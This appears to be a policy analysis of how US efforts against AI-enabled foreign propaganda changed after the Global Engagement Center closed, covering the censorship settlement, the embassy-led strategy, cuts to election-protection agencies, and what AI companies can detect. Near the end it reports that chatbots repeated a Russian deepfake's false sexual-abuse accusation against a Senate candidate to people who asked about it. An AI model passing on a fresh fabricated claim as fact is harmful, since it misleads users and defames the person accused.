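The State Department promised not to use electronic tools to "knowingly or intentionally suppress, censor, demonetize, or downgrade" the protected speech of Americans or American outlets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Daily Wire, Trump State Department Resolve Censorship Claims* (2026). A summary by the news aggregator Particle News adds that the department may not ask others to do so. It must report on its compliance every year until 2036 and train staff on the First Amendment in 2030 and 2035.

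The promise quoted by Bloomberg Law would not by itself stop the department from studying foreign propaganda or exposing the government behind it, but it could make officials more cautious about funding AI detection tools. If a tool finds a Russian story and lowers the ranking of American sites that repeat it, the department might have to show that it did not intend to affect those sites.

Luke Rosiak, writing for the winning side in *Daily Wire Wins Landmark Free Speech Victory In Censorship Lawsuit*, said that the State Department "admits role in censorship". When the Justice Department announced the settlement, it described the censorship as an allegation in the lawsuit. Lawfare, where DiResta is a contributing editor, argued that the change of administration had allowed both sides to turn disputed allegations into court-approved documents. The settlement is strong evidence of what the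 State Department may do now, but weaker evidence of what the GEC did, because the government had stopped contesting the case.

### What is established

The claim about grants has the best support. GEC money reached GDI and NewsGuard, and the GEC promoted detection tools to companies that could use them inside the United States. Critics have not shown how much advertising any American site lost as a result, or that the GEC intended such losses.

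The GEC sent the EIP only 15 tips about the 2020 election. At least one concerned Americans' political speech, but most named foreign outlets, and the published evidence does not show that any tip led a platform to remove an American's post.

GEC staff saw some Americans' posts while looking for foreign activity. The public evidence does not establish that the GEC ran a programme to monitor Americans, though the missing privacy assessments and unanswered questions make it hard to rule one out.

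## What does the United States now have against AI-enabled foreign propaganda?

The United States can still find and answer foreign propaganda in late 2026, but no single office does the GEC's job. The State Department has told its embassies to fight propaganda country by country and has asked companies about software that could help. The agencies that protected American elections have lost staff and specialist teams. Private companies now do much of the detection that the public hears about.

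The GEC focused mainly on audiences abroad, while other bodies protected American voters. The Foreign Malign Influence Center (FMIC), under the Director of National Intelligence, compiled intelligence on foreign influence operations. The FBI had a Foreign Influence Task Force. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) passed warnings to state and local election offices. Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, could attack the computers behind an operation.

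| Task | Who did it in 2024 | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad: detection | GEC analysts and contractors | Embassies, some State Department analysts, private companies |
| Abroad: exposure | GEC | Embassies |
| Abroad: help to foreign partners | GEC, through grants and a 21-country framework | Embassies, through local contacts |
| Abroad: counter-messaging | GEC, embassies, US-funded broadcasters | Embassies with military help, broadcasters with less money |
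| US elections: detection | FMIC, FBI, Cyber Command and other intelligence agencies | The same agencies without the FBI task force and with the FMIC's work dispersed; private companies |
| US elections: exposure | FMIC, Justice Department | No clearly responsible agency; private researchers |
| US elections: warning states and companies | FBI task force, CISA | A smaller CISA |

### Work abroad

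By 2024 the GEC was putting particular effort into Africa, helping governments there and publicly naming Russian operations, according to Just Security's *Is the U.S. Abandoning the Fight Against Foreign Information Operations?* It had also brought 21 countries into a framework for jointly countering such operations. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the State Department had told European governments it was ending these agreements. European Union members can still get help from the EU's own team for exposing foreign influence operations, but that team may be less help to the African governments that worked with the GEC.

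The main replacement for the Global Engagement Center is an instruction from Rubio to embassies and consulates to counter anti-American propaganda, given in a cable that news outlets obtained at the end of March 2026. The cable set five goals, which Uren (2026) quotes from The Guardian in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*: countering hostile messages, widening access to information, exposing what adversaries do, promoting friendly local voices, and "telling America's story". Embassies are to recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders to spread the message.

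The cable recommends AI, without naming a product, and Community Notes, according to the Reuters report *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'* (Satter, 2026). Community Notes is the system on X through which users write corrections to posts. X shows a correction only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Uren doubts that Community Notes will do much against an organised campaign. A note checks one claim but leaves the network that spread it in place. A hostile group can also block a note by making opinion about it look divided.

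The cable also tells diplomats to coordinate with the Pentagon's psychological operations units, which traditionally try to sway enemy soldiers. Such units have worked with embassies before. *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, cites one that supported the US embassy in Colombia against drug trafficking in the 1990s. But deception that helps in battle can damage the trust an embassy needs for its other work, and the two departments have clashed before. Satter notes that during Trump's first term, military teams ran fake accounts that cast doubt on China's COVID-19 vaccine, although State Department officials had objected.

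FDD nevertheless welcomed the cable and said it should ease worries about the loss of the GEC. Its main example of what is at stake is Niger, where Russian influence operations began by 2020 and helped create the conditions for the government to end its military agreement with Washington. The United States lost a base that had cost $280 million. Niger's case is a good reason to take propaganda in Africa seriously, but it does little to support the old arrangements because the GEC was open the whole time.

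Embassies are probably better at answering open propaganda than at uncovering hidden networks. They know the local language and press, and they don't need special software to notice open campaigns such as the Lego-style animations and rap tracks that Iran used to reach audiences around the world in 2026, an example FDD also gives. A covert network is harder to detect because its accounts may be spread over many countries, and each embassy sees only a few of them. The GEC's analysts could at least search for matching text across countries.

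The State Department has started looking for ways to counter foreign propaganda again. In May 2026, 13 months after Rubio closed R/FIMI, it used a notice titled *Digital Analytics for Countering Foreign Adversarial Propaganda* (2026) to ask companies what they could offer for finding influence networks, detecting deepfakes, and linking online activity to real-world behaviour. The office that handles planning and resources for public diplomacy issued the notice, gave companies about two weeks to reply, and promised no contract. Any tool the department buys will have to comply with the April 2026 settlement, which limits what the department may do to Americans' speech.

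Other notices suggest that some analysis continues on a small scale. In May, the State Department (2026) advertised a remote research job, for 8 to 20 hours a week, analysing foreign influence operations and drafting replies to them. It has also advertised a temporary post of at most 1,040 hours in its public affairs bureau's Media Monitoring Unit. In July, U.S. Embassy London's *Media Monitoring* (2026) invited bids for weekday monitoring of Iranian propaganda aimed at global audiences. Job and contract notices are a poor guide to total staffing, but the work described in these is much smaller in scale than that of the GEC, which had 120 people and $61 million.

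In October 2026 the department explained its strategy in response to a congressional request, according to Intelligence Online's *Influenceurs, décentralisation… la stratégie de contre-propagande de Marco Rubio remodelée* (2026). The strategy is decentralised, uses influencers, and treats promoting free speech as the main answer to disinformation.

That approach requires the United States to have ways to reach people, and the administration has cut funding for the broadcasters that did so, including Voice of America and Radio Free Asia. Sarah Rogers, Trump's nominee to run the agency that oversees them, told senators in July 2026 that China spends about $40 billion a year on propaganda and influence operations. "I have $1 billion," she said, most of which goes on salaries and running costs (IANS, *US vows stronger push against Chinese propaganda*, 2026). The figures aren't directly comparable,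 because hers is one agency's budget and China's is an estimate for the whole country. Rogers also argued that America was still winning, because people with a choice would rather move there than to China.

### American elections

In 2024 several agencies worked on the same Russian campaigns. CNN reported that Cyber Command hacked at least two Russian companies that were publishing invented news stories for voters in six swing states. One source said the hacking slowed the Russians down, though they kept publishing until the election. Before the hacking, the Justice Department had seized internet domains that the companies used. Just before Election Day, the FMIC used intelligence to warn the public about AI-generated videos that claimed to show voter fraud.

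The GEC played a small part in this by publishing US intelligence on Russian meddling before the vote. But the later cuts to election protection were separate decisions that keeping the GEC would not have prevented.

Attorney General Pam Bondi dissolved the FBI task force in a February 2025 memo. Its staff of about 30 had, among other duties, told Facebook and Twitter what foreign spies were doing on their platforms. Bondi said she wanted to free resources for more urgent work and end the risk of "further weaponization". The FBI says its counterintelligence division and field offices still pursue foreign influence cases. Current and former officials told CNN that the memo discourages agents from taking on cases about Russia and elections.

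In August 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced that it would close the FMIC, calling it redundant, and said the center's core functions would move elsewhere in the office. By then ODNI had lost more than 500 people, or roughly 30 percent of its staff, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that opposes the cuts, says the result is fragmentation. Analysts elsewhere may well still study the same operations, but no body is obviously responsible for telling the public about them. ODNI did not answer CNN's questions about how it planned to counter foreign influence.

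CISA paused its election security work in 2025 and moved its election specialists to other jobs or put them on leave. The agency has lost about a third of its workforce, and the Brennan Center cites reports that the losses include more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation about elections. CISA told CNN that it had issued 38 joint advisories since January 2025 and would keep election officials informed. Those advisories concern cybersecurity, so they do not replace warnings about propaganda.

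*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by October 2026, a month before the midterms, people in state government and industry were describing weaker cooperation with federal agencies. Cyber Command can still attack foreign operators, and its new head, Joshua Rudd, promised senators that he would protect elections from foreign interference. But such attacks are secret and do not help a county election official decide whether a video is real.

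### What companies can see

AI companies also find foreign operations. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has uncovered several, including a suspected Iranian effort to interfere in US elections. The Brennan Center notes that OpenAI and Meta have both published reports on such campaigns. Companies can detect them by looking for coordinated fake accounts or for suspicious use of the APIs that bots use to generate text in bulk.

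A company that runs a chatbot can examine what an account asks for and compare the chatbot's output with what later appears online. An outside researcher who finds a fake news article sees only the finished text and may be unable to link it to others by the same operators.

OpenAI sees only what happens on its own product. Propagandists can use a competitor's model or run an open one on their own computers, where no company monitors its use. OpenAI also has limited means of finding out who ordered an operation or paid its staff. Intelligence agencies may learn this by intercepting messages or recruiting sources. The company can ban accounts but cannot seize domains or impose sanctions.

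The company also cannot easily tell whether an operation worked, because it knows what its model wrote for the operators but not how many people later read or believed it.

Other companies see other parts of foreign propaganda operations. Recorded Future, a cyber intelligence firm, found that one Russian network had set up at least 200 fake websites since March 2025, according to CNN. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) uses threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors as a "glimpse" of how foreign tactics are changing. Companies choose what to include in such reports and whether to publish them.

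The clearest case from the 2026 midterms is a probably AI-generated video about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. It appeared on October 20, the day after early voting began, and falsely accused him of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other independent researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar lie about Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

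Jessica Brandt, a former director of the FMIC, told the story in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. She was most concerned that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation the next morning to people who asked about it. Chatbots are prone to this when a story is new, because the false version may be the only one they can find. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards the month before.

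A prompt public statement that a video is a Russian fake informs voters and also gives chatbots accurate information to find, which hardly mattered when the GEC opened. Others outside government could make such a statement, but the government may be the first to know who made the video.

Talarico won the seat, though he might have won by more without the video. There is no public evidence that it or any other foreign operation changed the result of a midterm race.

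### How much does the gap matter?

Critics say the cuts came at the worst time. The Brennan Center says AI is making foreign operations harder to detect just as the government loses the people who looked for them. Timothy Haugh, who led Cyber Command until Trump fired him in April 2025, told CNN that the government now has fewer ways to punish or expose such operations. The Atlantic Council's *In the fight against foreign information manipulation* called the result a "dangerous vacuum". The administration also expected, in its own intelligence assessment, that foreign powers would keep using AI to target American voters.

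There is good evidence that AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce, but less evidence that it has made operations harder to catch. Researchers linked the Talarico video to a Russian group within two weeks, though nobody can count the operations that went unnoticed. A former FBI official worried that "we won't know it until after the fact" if Russia influenced another election.

New election-related web addresses are weaker evidence of a growing threat than they seem, because many could belong to candidates, campaigners or local news sites. PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) reported that people registered about 1,300 addresses containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026.

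Defenders of the cuts say the offices were weak or duplicated one another. Two people who helped create the GEC told Defense One (2025) that putting it in the State Department was a fatal error, because it had no authority over the department's bureaus, and that it should have been part of the National Security Council. The Congressional Research Service noted that other agencies had better-funded programmes. This was a reasonable argument for closing the GEC while those programmes were growing, but it is less convincing now that the administration has cut several of them too.

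Rubio objected that the government should not decide what counts as disinformation. Just Security agrees that controlling content is the wrong approach, but argues that officials can expose who is behind a message without ruling on whether it is true. This distinction is useful but does not settle every case. FMIC reports in 2024 said that Russian operations generally favoured Trump and Iranian ones tended to favour Kamala Harris. Even if accurate, those reports could have affected how Americans voted. The 2026 cable has narrowed the disagreement, because Rubio now wants diplomats themselves to expose foreign falsehoods.

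A third argument is that the public copes well. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, says Americans proved resilient to deepfakes in 2024 by staying sceptical, and should keep doing so instead of relying on the government. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI did not cause the catastrophe some people feared that year, but warn against mistaking this for stability. The FMIC, the FBI task force and CISA's election team were all still working in 2024, however, so it is unclear how much the public's resilience depended on their help.

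Whether people can continue to cope with propaganda depends partly on how persuasive AI is. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, told CNN that foreign governments would be able to "whisper in the ear of anyone they target". Experiments support this fear, having found that AI can be very persuasive in conversation. But participants in these experiments are already paying attention to the AI, while most propaganda has to compete for attention.

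In the attack on Talarico, the operators made up a claim about the candidate and other people's chatbots repeated it, so the attack did not depend on that kind of persuasion. Someone who asks a chatbot whether an accusation exists may simply believe the answer. A different risk is that a foreign operator could argue openly with people in private conversations and hide only who was paying. The GEC's text searches could not have found those conversations, and a diplomat writing Community Notes can't either, but the company whose model the operator used might be able to.
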